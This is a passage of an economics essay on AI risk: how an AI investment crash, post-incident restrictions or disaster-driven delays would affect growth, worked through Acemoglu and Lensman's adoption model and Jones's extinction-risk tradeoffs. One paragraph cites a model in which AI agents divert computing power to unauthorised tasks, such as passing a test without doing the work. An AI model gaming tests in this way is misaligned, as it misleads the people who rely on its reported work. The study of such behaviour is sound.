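The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, warns in *Progress and peril* (2026) that opaque deals between AI companies add to the danger. In these deals, chip makers and data-centre owners buy stakes in AI developers, which promise to buy chips or computing power. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer. The developer uses the money to rent a data centre, and the data centre's owner uses the rent to buy chips. All three look busy, although none of the money came from people who use AI. If investors then lose faith in the developer, all three lose revenue at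 once.

The losses could also reach lenders far from the technology industry. Private credit funds, which lend to companies without being banks, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their loans. Banks have lent to these funds, and the BIS warns that nobody can see clearly how much is at risk.

Households would lose too. The US stock market was worth 226% of GDP in January 2026, up from 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 20% fall in share prices would therefore wipe out wealth equal to 45% of GDP. If shareholders cut their spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, demand would fall by about 1.4% of GDP, with some of that fall occurring abroad.

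The IMF's latest estimate of the total damage from an AI slump is surprisingly small. Its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI fails to raise productivity and investment drops sharply. Lower investment directly reduces US output by 0.8%, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Falling share prices, tighter credit and higher bond yields bring the loss to 1.8% in the United States and 1.1% worldwide by 2028. An IMF official quoted in *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) thinks even this would be unlikely to cause a global recession.

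If that 1.8% were lost for good, it would cancel less than three months of the extra growth if growth rose to 10% a year, or about three and a half years of it if growth rose to 2.5%. A crash that brought down banks could do much more lasting damage, as earlier banking crises did. But the IMF's scenario begins with AI falling short of expectations, so it includes little acceleration for a crash to end. It is harder to say what a crash would do if the technology worked but investors had paid too much for it.

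### What a crash would slow, and what would survive

Companies that rely on outside money would get into trouble first. An AI developer that spends more than it earns would have to shrink its next training run and test fewer ideas. It would also rent less computing power, so data-centre owners would order fewer chips. Chip makers might then postpone new factories, and since these take years to build, chips could stay scarce after investors came back.

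Investment could fall to half its expected 2027 level before the amount of computing power shrank. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year, the five companies would have about $2.2 trillion of it after the spending expected up to 2027, and maintaining that stock would take about $540 billion a year. If they stopped investing altogether, 42% of the stock would be left after three years. These estimates count everything the companies own as AI capital. They may also overstate the decline, because owners who were short of cash would probably keep old chips running for longer.

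A trained model is a set of files, so if the company that made it failed, a new owner could sell access to it without paying to train it again. Published research would remain available, and engineers who lost their jobs would take what they know elsewhere. Data centres would have new owners. If one cost $10 billion to build and a buyer got it for $3 billion in a bankruptcy sale, the buyer could make money at prices that had ruined the first owner.

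Cheap computing after a crash could even speed up the adoption of existing AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only a tenth of the tasks it could do, so in principle use could grow tenfold without better models. The crash would mainly delay growth that depends on AI learning new tasks.

### Railways, the internet and their investors

The BIS compares the AI boom with canal building in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. In each case investors put more money into a real breakthrough than it could return, and a recession followed.

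British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but the rail network kept growing. It went from about 2,400 miles to 6,600 in those five years, as companies finished lines that Parliament had already approved, and by 1860 it exceeded 10,000 miles.

The dot-com crash did not end the acceleration in US productivity that began in the mid-1990s. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78%, and Global Crossing, which had spent billions on fibre-optic cables, went bankrupt in 2002. A company from Singapore bought a majority stake for $250 million, and the cables went on carrying data. The crash came in the middle of a period, from 1995 to 2004, when US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year, about twice as fast as in the previous two decades. Productivity growth slowed only around 2005, probably because businesses had already made the easiest gains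 from computers and the internet.

Electrification is a less comforting precedent. Factories kept adopting electric motors through the 1930s, but the Great Depression still left American consumption well below its earlier path. Bank failures and bad policy caused much of that shortfall, so it can't all be blamed on the electricity boom.

Railway track and buried cable last for decades, so a later generation could use what bankrupt companies left behind. AI chips, however, may be worth little after about four years. Buyers who waited five years for the economy to recover would get useful buildings and grid connections, but most of the chips inside would be out of date.

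Investment could also stop permanently without a crash. The BIS models an economy in which automation shifts income from workers to the owners of AI, who spend less of it on goods and services. Companies then expect fewer customers for whatever they might automate next, so they stop investing. Growth rises at first but later falls below its old rate of 2%, so growth is lost rather than delayed. This outcome depends on how much companies will need ordinary consumers to buy what AI produces, which nobody yet knows.

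### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear harm to the health of people nearby. US regulators had approved a new reactor in 1978 but did not approve another until 2012. The far worse explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its nuclear plants.

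American nuclear power was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the two accidents do not fully explain the industry's decline. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that among plants finished before the accident, building costs roughly tripled, after inflation, between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected after the 1973 oil shock. Utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that many cancellations came before the accident.

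The accident still made things worse. Regulators demanded changes to half-built plants, and high interest rates made the delays expensive. But safety rules explain only part of the rise in costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traces most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that extra work came from new rules and some from poor management, and the two are hard to separate.

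In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, Csereklyei (2014) compared 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced the number of new reactors worldwide, but Three Mile Island did not. In some regions, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten or twenty years.

Even in the United States, the halt applied only to new reactors. Utilities finished many of the plants they had started, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% in 1980 to about 20% in the 1990s. France kept building new reactors, and their share of its electricity rose from about a quarter to three quarters in the 1980s. An accident seems to stop a technology for a long time mainly where it was already struggling and people had an alternative, as they did with coal and gas. If AI kept getting cheaper and firms had come to rely on it, a ban would hurt voters more than the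 end of reactor building did.

### Restrictions after AI incidents

In November 2026 California barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A good average safety record evidently does not protect a company from restrictions when its cars make a mistake few human drivers would.

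An earlier incident ended one company's robotaxi business but did not stop the technology. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year, but Waymo kept expanding.

California could act quickly because driverless cars need permits. Most office work with AI doesn't need a permit, so a backlash would probably fall hardest on jobs that governments already license, such as driving and medicine. That could slow growth more than the size of those industries suggests, because some of them may be weak links. A law that reserved 3% of tasks for people could eventually lower growth to the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti simulate, for as long as the law lasted.

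An incident could also cause both a crash and a backlash. The IMF lists cyberattacks and incidents involving advanced AI models among the events that could set off a fall in AI shares. Investors who feared new restrictions would have another reason to sell, much as utilities became warier of building reactors when the rules might change during construction.

### The cost of a delay

A delay in the acceleration leaves output lower than it would have been, even after the delay ends. The table shows how much lower output is when growth rises from 2% to a higher rate later than it otherwise would have.

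| Length of delay | Rise to 10% | Rise to 3.5% | Rise to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 55% | 14% | 5% |
| 30 years | 91% | 36% | 14% |

The loss from a three-year slump in investment would thus be far larger than the IMF's 1.8% if AI were about to raise growth to 10%. A halt as long as the one in American reactor approvals would prevent almost all the benefits AI could have brought in those decades, though growth could still speed up afterwards.

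A halt in one country would not stop the others. After Italy closed its reactors, it imported electricity from France, much of it nuclear. AI services cross borders more easily than electricity does, so a ban in one country might move the data centres abroad without stopping people at home from using them. To end the acceleration everywhere, most of the large economies would have to keep similar restrictions in place permanently, which they never did with nuclear power.

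## Does the case for slower adoption depend on what a disaster leaves behind?

The case for slower adoption depends largely on whether a disaster's harm would last. If AI caused a disaster that did its damage only once, the risk might justify waiting a few years before using AI widely. If the harm continued every year and grew as AI improved, waiting for decades could make sense, and a faster-growing technology could justify a longer wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), presents the clearest model of this. Its equations are simple enough that readers can change one assumption at a time and see how the recommended delay changes.

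### Two technologies and a possible disaster

In the model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology of quality Q_O and can switch to a new one of quality Q_N. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology or αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector. The new technology improves at a rate of g_N a year, faster than the old one's rate of g_O, whether or not anyone uses it.

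In a disaster, the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. From then on, each sector that uses it suffers damages of δQ_N every year, where Q_N is the technology's quality and δ varies by sector. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. They make damages proportional to quality because a more capable technology should do more harm when misused. For example, a model that writes better can also write more convincing lies.

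After a disaster, a sector would usually want to return to the old technology, but there is a chance η that it can't. Secondary schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will happen. Society starts with a belief μ that one is coming, and if it is, the hazard rate is λ. Each year without a disaster lowers the belief:

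dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose 20 out of 100 possible futures contain a disaster, with an average wait of 20 years (so λ is 5% a year). After 20 years without a disaster, about 7 of those 20 futures are still possible, along with all 80 safe ones, so the chance of a disaster has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

### When a sector should switch

A hypothetical planner wants to maximise total output minus damages, discounting future years at a rate ρ. For each sector, the planner compares this year's gain from the new technology, αQ_N − Q_O, with the loss it risks this year.

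The loss takes three steps to work out. The chance that the disaster strikes this year is μλ, and the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology is η. The cost of being stuck is the difference between two streams of output. An amount that starts at Q and grows at rate g forever is worth Q/(ρ − g) today, so a sector that could go back to the old technology would be worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O). A stuck sector is worth (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N), which is negative if damages exceed output. The sector should switch when

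αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

This is equation 7 in the paper, and it largely answers the question. A sector that can switch back does so immediately and loses nothing, so all the expected harm comes from sectors that cannot. If η were zero, the right-hand side would be zero too, and every sector should switch to the new technology as soon as it was better, however likely the disaster.

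To find out which sectors should switch at a given time, divide by Q_N and look for the level of damages at which gain and loss are equal. Call this threshold L, and let q be the quality gap, ln(Q_N/Q_O). The result is equation 8:

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)

The left-hand side is the present value of the net harm in a stuck sector at the threshold. The first term on the right is this year's gain divided by the chance of getting stuck this year. This term grows as the technology improves and as the belief in a disaster falls, so the planner can accept greater potential harm. The last term subtracts the old-technology output that a stuck sector gives up. Every sector with δ below L should use the new technology.

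### Forty years or sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2% for the old technology. The new technology grows at either 2.6% or 3.8%, values they base on a forecast of what AI and other automation could add to US growth. Both technologies start with the same quality, and α is 1. The initial probability of a disaster is 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. The expected wait is 20 years. Half of all sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and damages range evenly from one to five times output. They offer no data for these last two assumptions.

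Working out adoption in year 40 takes only a few lines. The belief has fallen to

0.2e^(−2) / (0.2e^(−2) + 0.8) = 3.3%

The yearly chance that a sector gets stuck, μλη, is therefore 0.0327 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.00082. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, the quality gap is 40 × 0.006 = 0.24, so e^(−q) is 0.787, and

L = 1 + 0.014 × (0.213/0.00082 − 0.787/0.02) ≈ 4.1

If it grows at 3.8%, the quality gap is 0.72, e^(−q) is 0.487, and

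L = 1 + 0.002 × (0.513/0.00082 − 0.487/0.02) ≈ 2.2

Since damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5, the share of sectors below the threshold L is (L − 1)/4, which is 78% with the slower technology and 30% with the faster one. The same calculation for other years gives the path of adoption, as long as no disaster has happened.

| Year | Adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6% | Adoption if it grows at 3.8% |
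|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. It takes about 43 years to complete with the slower technology and 59 with the faster one. The last sectors adopt the faster technology only when it is almost three times as productive as the old one.

With the slower technology, no sector should switch before year 18, partly because both technologies are assumed to start at the same quality. If the slower technology started out 20% better than the old one, the first sectors would switch in year 3, but full adoption would still take 35 years.

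### Why faster growth can mean a longer wait

Surprisingly, the table shows a better technology spreading more slowly. In a sector with damages of three times output, if output with the old technology in year 40 is 100, the slower technology would raise it to 127. The expected loss from possibly getting stuck is 19 a year, so the sector should switch. The faster technology would raise output to 205, but the expected loss is 172 a year, so the sector should wait. Compared with the slower technology, the faster one offers about four times the gain but nine times the expected loss.

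The loss grows so much because damages grow with the technology. A harm that starts at 1 and grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or 71. If it grows at 3.8%, its present value is 500. The benefits grow too, but a planner can wait some years and still get nearly all of them, whereas the damages in a stuck sector continue forever.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this holds generally when damages exceed the new technology's output (their Proposition 2). Faster growth may speed up optimal adoption at first, as it does in the table until about year 22, but eventually it always reduces it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls towards zero. With growth of 3.99%, less than 2% of sectors should have switched by year 40.

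When damages are smaller than output, faster growth is instead a reason to switch sooner, because it shortens the time a stuck sector is worse off than with the old technology (Proposition 4). The sector still produces something after subtracting damages, and its net output grows faster than the old technology's. Suppose damages are half of output and the disaster comes in year 10. The stuck sector is then worse off for about 29 years after the disaster if the new technology grows at 3.8%, and for about 106 years if it grows at 2.6%.

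The next table gives the year in which a sector should switch, again if no disaster has happened. The first row uses the condition for small damages in the *Online Appendix* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). Under this condition, a sector can return to the new technology after a disaster once that becomes worthwhile.

| Yearly damages relative to the new technology's output | Switch if it grows at 2.6% | Switch if it grows at 3.8% |
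|---|---|---|
| Half | Year 9 | Year 2 |
| Equal | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Three times | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Five times | Year 43 | Year 59 |

With these numbers, the order reverses when damages reach about 1.3 times output. The case for slowing down a fast technology therefore depends on whether its gains survive the disaster, meaning that people eventually end up better off than if they had never switched. If the gains survive, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner, but it makes switching a worse mistake if the harm outweighs the gains forever.

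The abstract of the working paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) linked faster growth to slower adoption whenever damages are proportional to productivity gains. The published abstract adds the condition that damages must be large. Nobody knows how large they would be, but Acemoglu and Lensman point out that any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even if damages are small on average.

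### Harm that nobody can switch off

A sector whose damages are three times its output leaves society worse off than having no sector at all. People would surely want to close it, even if they had forgotten how to run it in the old way, but the model doesn't include that option. Being stuck therefore means more than ordinary irreversibility, since the harm has to continue whatever people do.

If people could close a stuck sector and live without what it produced, the most they could lose would be its output, permanently. The condition for switching would then be the same as when damages equal output, so every sector in the calibration should switch by year 18 if the technology grows at 2.6%, and by year 9 if it grows at 3.8%. These waits are much shorter than when a stuck sector can't be closed, and faster growth shortens them. Faster growth therefore justifies slower adoption only if a disaster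 does lasting damage beyond the lost output.

A level loss delays adoption even less. Suppose every sector using the new technology lost five years of output in the disaster but suffered no further harm. The expected yearly loss would be 5μλQ_N, and sectors should switch after about six and a half years with the slower technology or two and a half with the faster one. Five years of output is far more than any country has lost in a peacetime disaster since 1870, so the delay would be shorter for most one-off disasters.

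How likely AI is to leave people stuck depends on why they cannot go back, and one possible reason is that they lose the skills they would need. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population in which adopting AI costs nothing, but going back requires people to relearn what they have forgotten. Experts adopt AI only when it earns them more than working without it. Once they rely on it, they go back only if enough of the holdouts relearn their skills before switching to AI themselves. A temporary advantage can lock people in if it lasts long enough, and this takes less time when skills fade faster. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds that skill erosion can lock in widespread use. It adds that making AI outputs more varied can make adoption harder to reverse, because people have less reason to do without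 AI when the work it helps produce is less alike.

People in these models cannot return to the old technology, but they could still turn the new one off. If a hospital turned off its AI after its doctors could no longer read scans without it, the hospital would have to do fewer scans until it had trained new doctors. The loss would be serious but would shrink as people relearned, so damages that grow forever are a poor way to model it.

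Downloadable models fit better, since developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. The harm from one that could design viruses might even grow as computers got cheaper. But an epidemic would harm every sector, including those that had never used AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a sector avoids the harm by keeping the old technology, which is true of bad chatbots in schools but not of engineered diseases. Delaying the model's release could help against such diseases, but delaying its use in schools, farms or banks would not.

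Slower adoption often wouldn't prevent the harms that best match the lasting damage in the model. Disinformation may be an exception. If social media companies used AI to spread it and voters could no longer remove corrupt governments, the harm would come from adoption itself and might also be very hard to stop.

People can adopt AI sooner if they can still go back to working without it. If only a tenth of sectors were unable to go back, rather than half, full adoption would take 22 years instead of 43 with the slower technology, and 34 instead of 59 with the faster one. A firm could, for example, keep some staff who practise doing the work without AI. Such precautions cost money, but far less than leaving a technology unused for decades.

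### How much depends on the discount rate

The calibrated delays are so long partly because the 4% discount rate is barely above the 3.8% growth rate. With a 5% discount rate and everything else unchanged, full adoption takes 36 years with the slower technology and 32 with the faster one. Adoption of the faster technology is ahead throughout, so the reversal disappears from the calibration. Proposition 2 is still correct, but faster growth would begin to slow adoption only after every sector has switched.

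The model also cannot deal with the accelerations in growth that interest people most. It requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, because otherwise the future would have infinite value. Growth of 10% therefore requires a discount rate above 10%. Full adoption then takes about 12 years if the discount rate is 12%, but about 50 years if it is 10.2%. Nobody can measure a discount rate that precisely, so the model is little help in deciding how long to wait when growth is this fast.

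This sensitivity comes partly from assuming risk neutrality, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however rich they are. If people were risk averse, an extra dollar would be worth less to them as their incomes rose, so faster growth would raise the present value of distant damages by less. But risk aversion would also make people more afraid of losing most of what they have, so it could lengthen or shorten the delay.

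Risk neutrality also allows consumption to be negative. If the disaster struck just after the slower technology reached every sector, half of the sectors would be stuck with it, and damages there would average three times output. Total output minus damages would be about minus 80% of what the old technology could have produced. People cannot consume less than nothing, so much of this harm has to be something other than lost goods, such as deaths or lost freedom. A planner can still assign a value to those harms, but the answer then depends largely on that value.

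### Damages that stop growing

The assumption that damages grow with the technology matters at least as much. In the *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman try a version in which a stuck sector's yearly damage starts at one to five times output, as before, but stays constant. The new technology's growing output eventually exceeds any fixed damage, so every sector will want to use it in the end, even after a disaster. Faster growth then always speeds up adoption. Solving their condition for the worst-affected sectors gives full adoption after about 20 years with the slower technology and 10 with the faster one, compared with 43 and 59 when damages grow.

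Acemoglu and Lensman consider growing damages more realistic for AI, since many of its dangers come from its rising capabilities. That seems right when an attacker uses each new model against the same target. But defenders also get better tools, and people learn to distrust fake videos or change how they test pupils. If damages started at five times output and adaptation shrank them by 5% a year relative to output, they would fall below output after 32 years. We can't tell from the historical record which pattern AI would follow, since none of the worst economic disasters came from a technology that kept improving.

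### Waiting is not free either

In the model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous as time passes, even if nobody uses it. No sector uses the slower technology for the first 18 years, yet the believed probability of a disaster still falls from 20% to 9%. Researchers could learn something about AI's dangers from laboratory tests, but they could hardly find out how chatbots change a school system in which nobody uses them. If people can learn about the harm only through use, the case for waiting is much weaker, as Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and favour a cap on how fast AI can spread, which regulators would revise as they learn more.

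In the model, the technology also keeps improving at the same rate while nobody uses it. But companies fund research partly from sales, and they find faults by watching people use their products. A long delay in adoption would probably lower the growth rate, and the model leaves out this effect.

Delay can be hard to reverse too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, studies when a government should pay to cut pollution if it is unsure how much harm the pollution does. Irreversible damage is a reason to act early, but a policy cost that the government cannot recover is a reason to wait and learn more. Acemoglu and Lensman include only the irreversibility of using the technology. In their model, a sector that has waited for 30 years can switch in a day at no cost, which is optimistic about how quickly people could rebuild companies, skills and supply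 chains after a long halt. American utilities, for example, did not resume building reactors where they had left off in 1979.

### Why firms might switch too soon

Even if all these changes shorten the best delay, firms may still adopt AI too early. A firm that switches keeps the extra output but bears only part of the damages. Its condition for switching is the same as the planner's, but with its private damages γ in place of the social damages δ, so it switches sooner as long as γ is below δ.

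Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting γ to the square root of δ, so that a firm whose technology does damage worth four times its output bears half of it. With the slower technology, 92% of sectors have switched by year 30, although only 29% should have. Adoption is complete after about 31 years instead of 43, and with the faster technology after about 40 instead of 59. The square root is just an example, and the gap would be larger if firms bore less of the damage.

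Firms may also adopt the most dangerous uses of AI first, if the sectors that do the most harm to others bear the least of that harm themselves. For example, AI-written disinformation could be a disaster for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform.

This problem can arise without lasting damage. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the work. Diverting more raises the chance of a loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Each investor treats that chance as fixed, although investors together raise it. In a one-sector economy, they may therefore build so much AI capacity that a small cut by everyone would make people better off, even though the loss happens only once.

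But a one-off loss justifies only a modest correction. In the earlier example of a disaster that destroys five years of output, firms that bore none of the loss would switch immediately, while the planner would have them wait between two and a half and six and a half years. Firms' failure to count the harm they do to others therefore justifies some regulation, but only lasting harm would justify a delay of several decades.

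### Taxes, bans and their limits

The simplest remedy in the model is a tax on using the new technology before a disaster, equal to the part of the expected harm that the firm ignores:

τ = μλη (δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

One example is a sector where damages are four times output, the firm bears half of those damages, and the technology grows at 2.6%. Without a tax, the firm would switch in year 29, but it should wait until about year 40. The right tax is 20% of the sector's potential output in year 29 and 12% in year 40. This share falls because people become more confident that no disaster is coming. The tax in money terms eventually falls to zero only if the hazard rate is higher than the technology's growth rate. Otherwise, the potential damage grows faster than people's confidence.

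The government would have to set a different tax for each sector, and it may not know enough to do so. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which firms switch. It works perfectly only if the sectors that harm society most also bear the most harm themselves. If that ranking is exactly reversed, so that the sectors that harm society most bear the least harm themselves, the best single tax keeps every sector on the old technology until a certain date and then lets them all switch at once. In the calibration, that date is year 35 with the slower technology and year 48 with the faster one.

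Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with low potential damages can use the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date. They prove that some such rule always improves on no regulation, provided that firms bear less than the full damages. The government has to know which sectors are dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous each one is. They compare the sandbox with the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

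Rules for one sector can also affect another. In Pinter's example, the software and consumer device sectors both use AI. When device makers add AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce and expensive. AI agents in software companies then have more reason to do useful work. Total diversion falls, so the market had been building too little AI capacity in the device sector. In this example, a small charge on AI can make people better or worse off, depending on which sector it applies to.

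A badly designed restriction could make lasting damage more likely. The blog post *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), a reply to the working paper, warns that a central regulator might push AI development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Since nobody can recall an open model, this would raise the chance of getting stuck, and the case for delay in the paper's model depends on that chance more than on any other. A government that slowed AI in offices and schools but drove developers to release more open models might give up growth and add to the harm it wanted to avoid.

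## How much risk of a permanent loss is faster growth worth?

For moderately risk-averse people, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% a year would be worth a one-time extinction risk of about 5%. A rise to 2.5% would be worth a risk of less than 1%. These limits depend on people's risk aversion, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave out of their model. The limits also assume that AI only makes people richer. If it also doubled their lifespans, the acceptable risk could exceed 25%.

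### A disaster that people survive

Suppose a gamble either doubles someone's consumption for good or cuts it to a fifth. A person who cared only about average consumption would accept up to a 56% chance of the bad outcome. Most people would want better odds, because losing most of what they have would hurt them more than doubling it would help. The higher their risk aversion (γ), the better the odds they would want. Economists usually write the benefit from consumption c as

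u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

or as ln c when γ is 1, a case called log utility. Let consumption today be 1, and let p be the chance of the bad outcome. Under log utility, refusing the gamble gives ln 1, which is zero, so the gamble breaks even when

(1 − p) × ln 2 + p × ln 0.2 = 0

Since ln 2 is 0.69 and ln 0.2 is −1.61, p is 0.69/2.30, or 30%. If γ is 2, utility is −1/c. That gives −1 today, −0.5 after doubling and −5 after the fall, and the gamble breaks even when

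−0.5 × (1 − p) − 5p = −1

so p is 0.5/4.5, or 11%. The next table repeats the calculation for larger prizes. The bad outcome is always a fall to a fifth.

| If the gamble succeeds, consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 30% | 11% | 3% |
| Rises tenfold | 59% | 18% | 4% |
| Rises a hundredfold | 74% | 20% | 4% |
| Becomes infinite | Any risk below 100% | 20% | 4% |

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. With γ at 2, a tenfold rise in consumption takes someone nine tenths of the way from today's utility to the ceiling, so the prospect of an even larger rise hardly changes how much risk they should accept. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough rise can justify almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner consider a γ of 1.5 realistic, which is high enough for a ceiling to exist.

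### The price of disasters

Robert Barro's *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009) models disasters such as the world wars and the Great Depression. With risk aversion γ between 3 and 4, the model can explain why investors demand much higher returns on shares than on safe bonds. It implies that society would give up about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, but only about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary booms and recessions. A rise in annual growth from 2% to 10% would make up for a 20% loss of GDP in less than three years, while a rise to 2.5% would take 45 years.

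*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that adding up such prices for several dangers can give the wrong answer. Suppose people face two equally bad risks, and would pay 30% of their consumption to remove either one alone. If removing each costs 25%, either project is worthwhile by itself. But with γ at 2, once people have removed one risk, removing the other is worth only 23% of what they have left, so they should stop there. Removing the second risk is worth less because people no longer have to fear suffering both disasters. A government that judged AI, epidemics and nuclear war one at a time could therefore approve every project and leave people worse off than if it had approved only some.

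### When to stop using a technology that could kill everyone

To compare extinction with other losses, someone has to decide how good it is to be alive. The formula −1/c is no help, because it is always negative, and death, with a utility of zero, would then look better than life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, solves this by adding a constant:

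u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

He chooses ū to match what Americans appear to pay for safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 the average American consumes. With γ = 2, this gives ū = 7. Utility is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption at a rate g and brings a hazard h of extinction. Using AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the lives at risk. People should therefore stop when

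u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/h

Here u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption, so the left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, since each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should use it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Under log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c times annual consumption, where c is consumption relative to its starting level, so ln c has to reach 4. This takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen about 55-fold. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

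With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That rise takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, people should stop after 2.4 years.

If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, g/h falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that to someone with average American consumption, so they should not use AI at all, even under log utility. When γ is 2, raising growth to 30% with a 1% hazard lengthens the best period of use only from 4.5 to 5.0 years.

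Poorer people have more reason to risk a catastrophe for faster growth. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, so they would accept the 2% hazard that the average American should refuse. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also warns that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than most people do, even though their choice would expose everyone.

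This first model is too favourable to AI because it assumes that consumption would not grow without AI and that people get all the growth at once if they survive. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best length of time to use AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

### Why the size of the acceleration matters so little

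Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. People either never use AI or accept a single extinction risk and then enjoy faster growth permanently. With γ at 2, total welfare is

W = 7/D − 1/(D + g)

D is the discount rate plus the yearly chance that a person dies of ordinary causes. Jones sets each at 1%, so D is 2%. Without AI, growth is 2% and W is 350 − 25, or 325. With 10% growth, W is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The gamble breaks even at an extinction risk of 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would only raise W to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

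The same method gives the limits for slower accelerations, including the experts' median forecast of 2.5% and the economists' median of 3.5% for very rapid AI progress.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.5% | 10% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite | Any risk below 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2, going from 2% growth to 3.5% justifies about as much risk as going from 10% to infinite growth, because people already have six sevenths of the greatest possible utility and ordinary growth would bring them much of the rest. The decision therefore depends less on whether AI brings 10% or 30% growth than on whether the risk is 2% or 6%.

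How an economy recovers matters much more if people survive. The next table keeps γ at 2 and compares extinction with a disaster that immediately destroys 80% of consumption.

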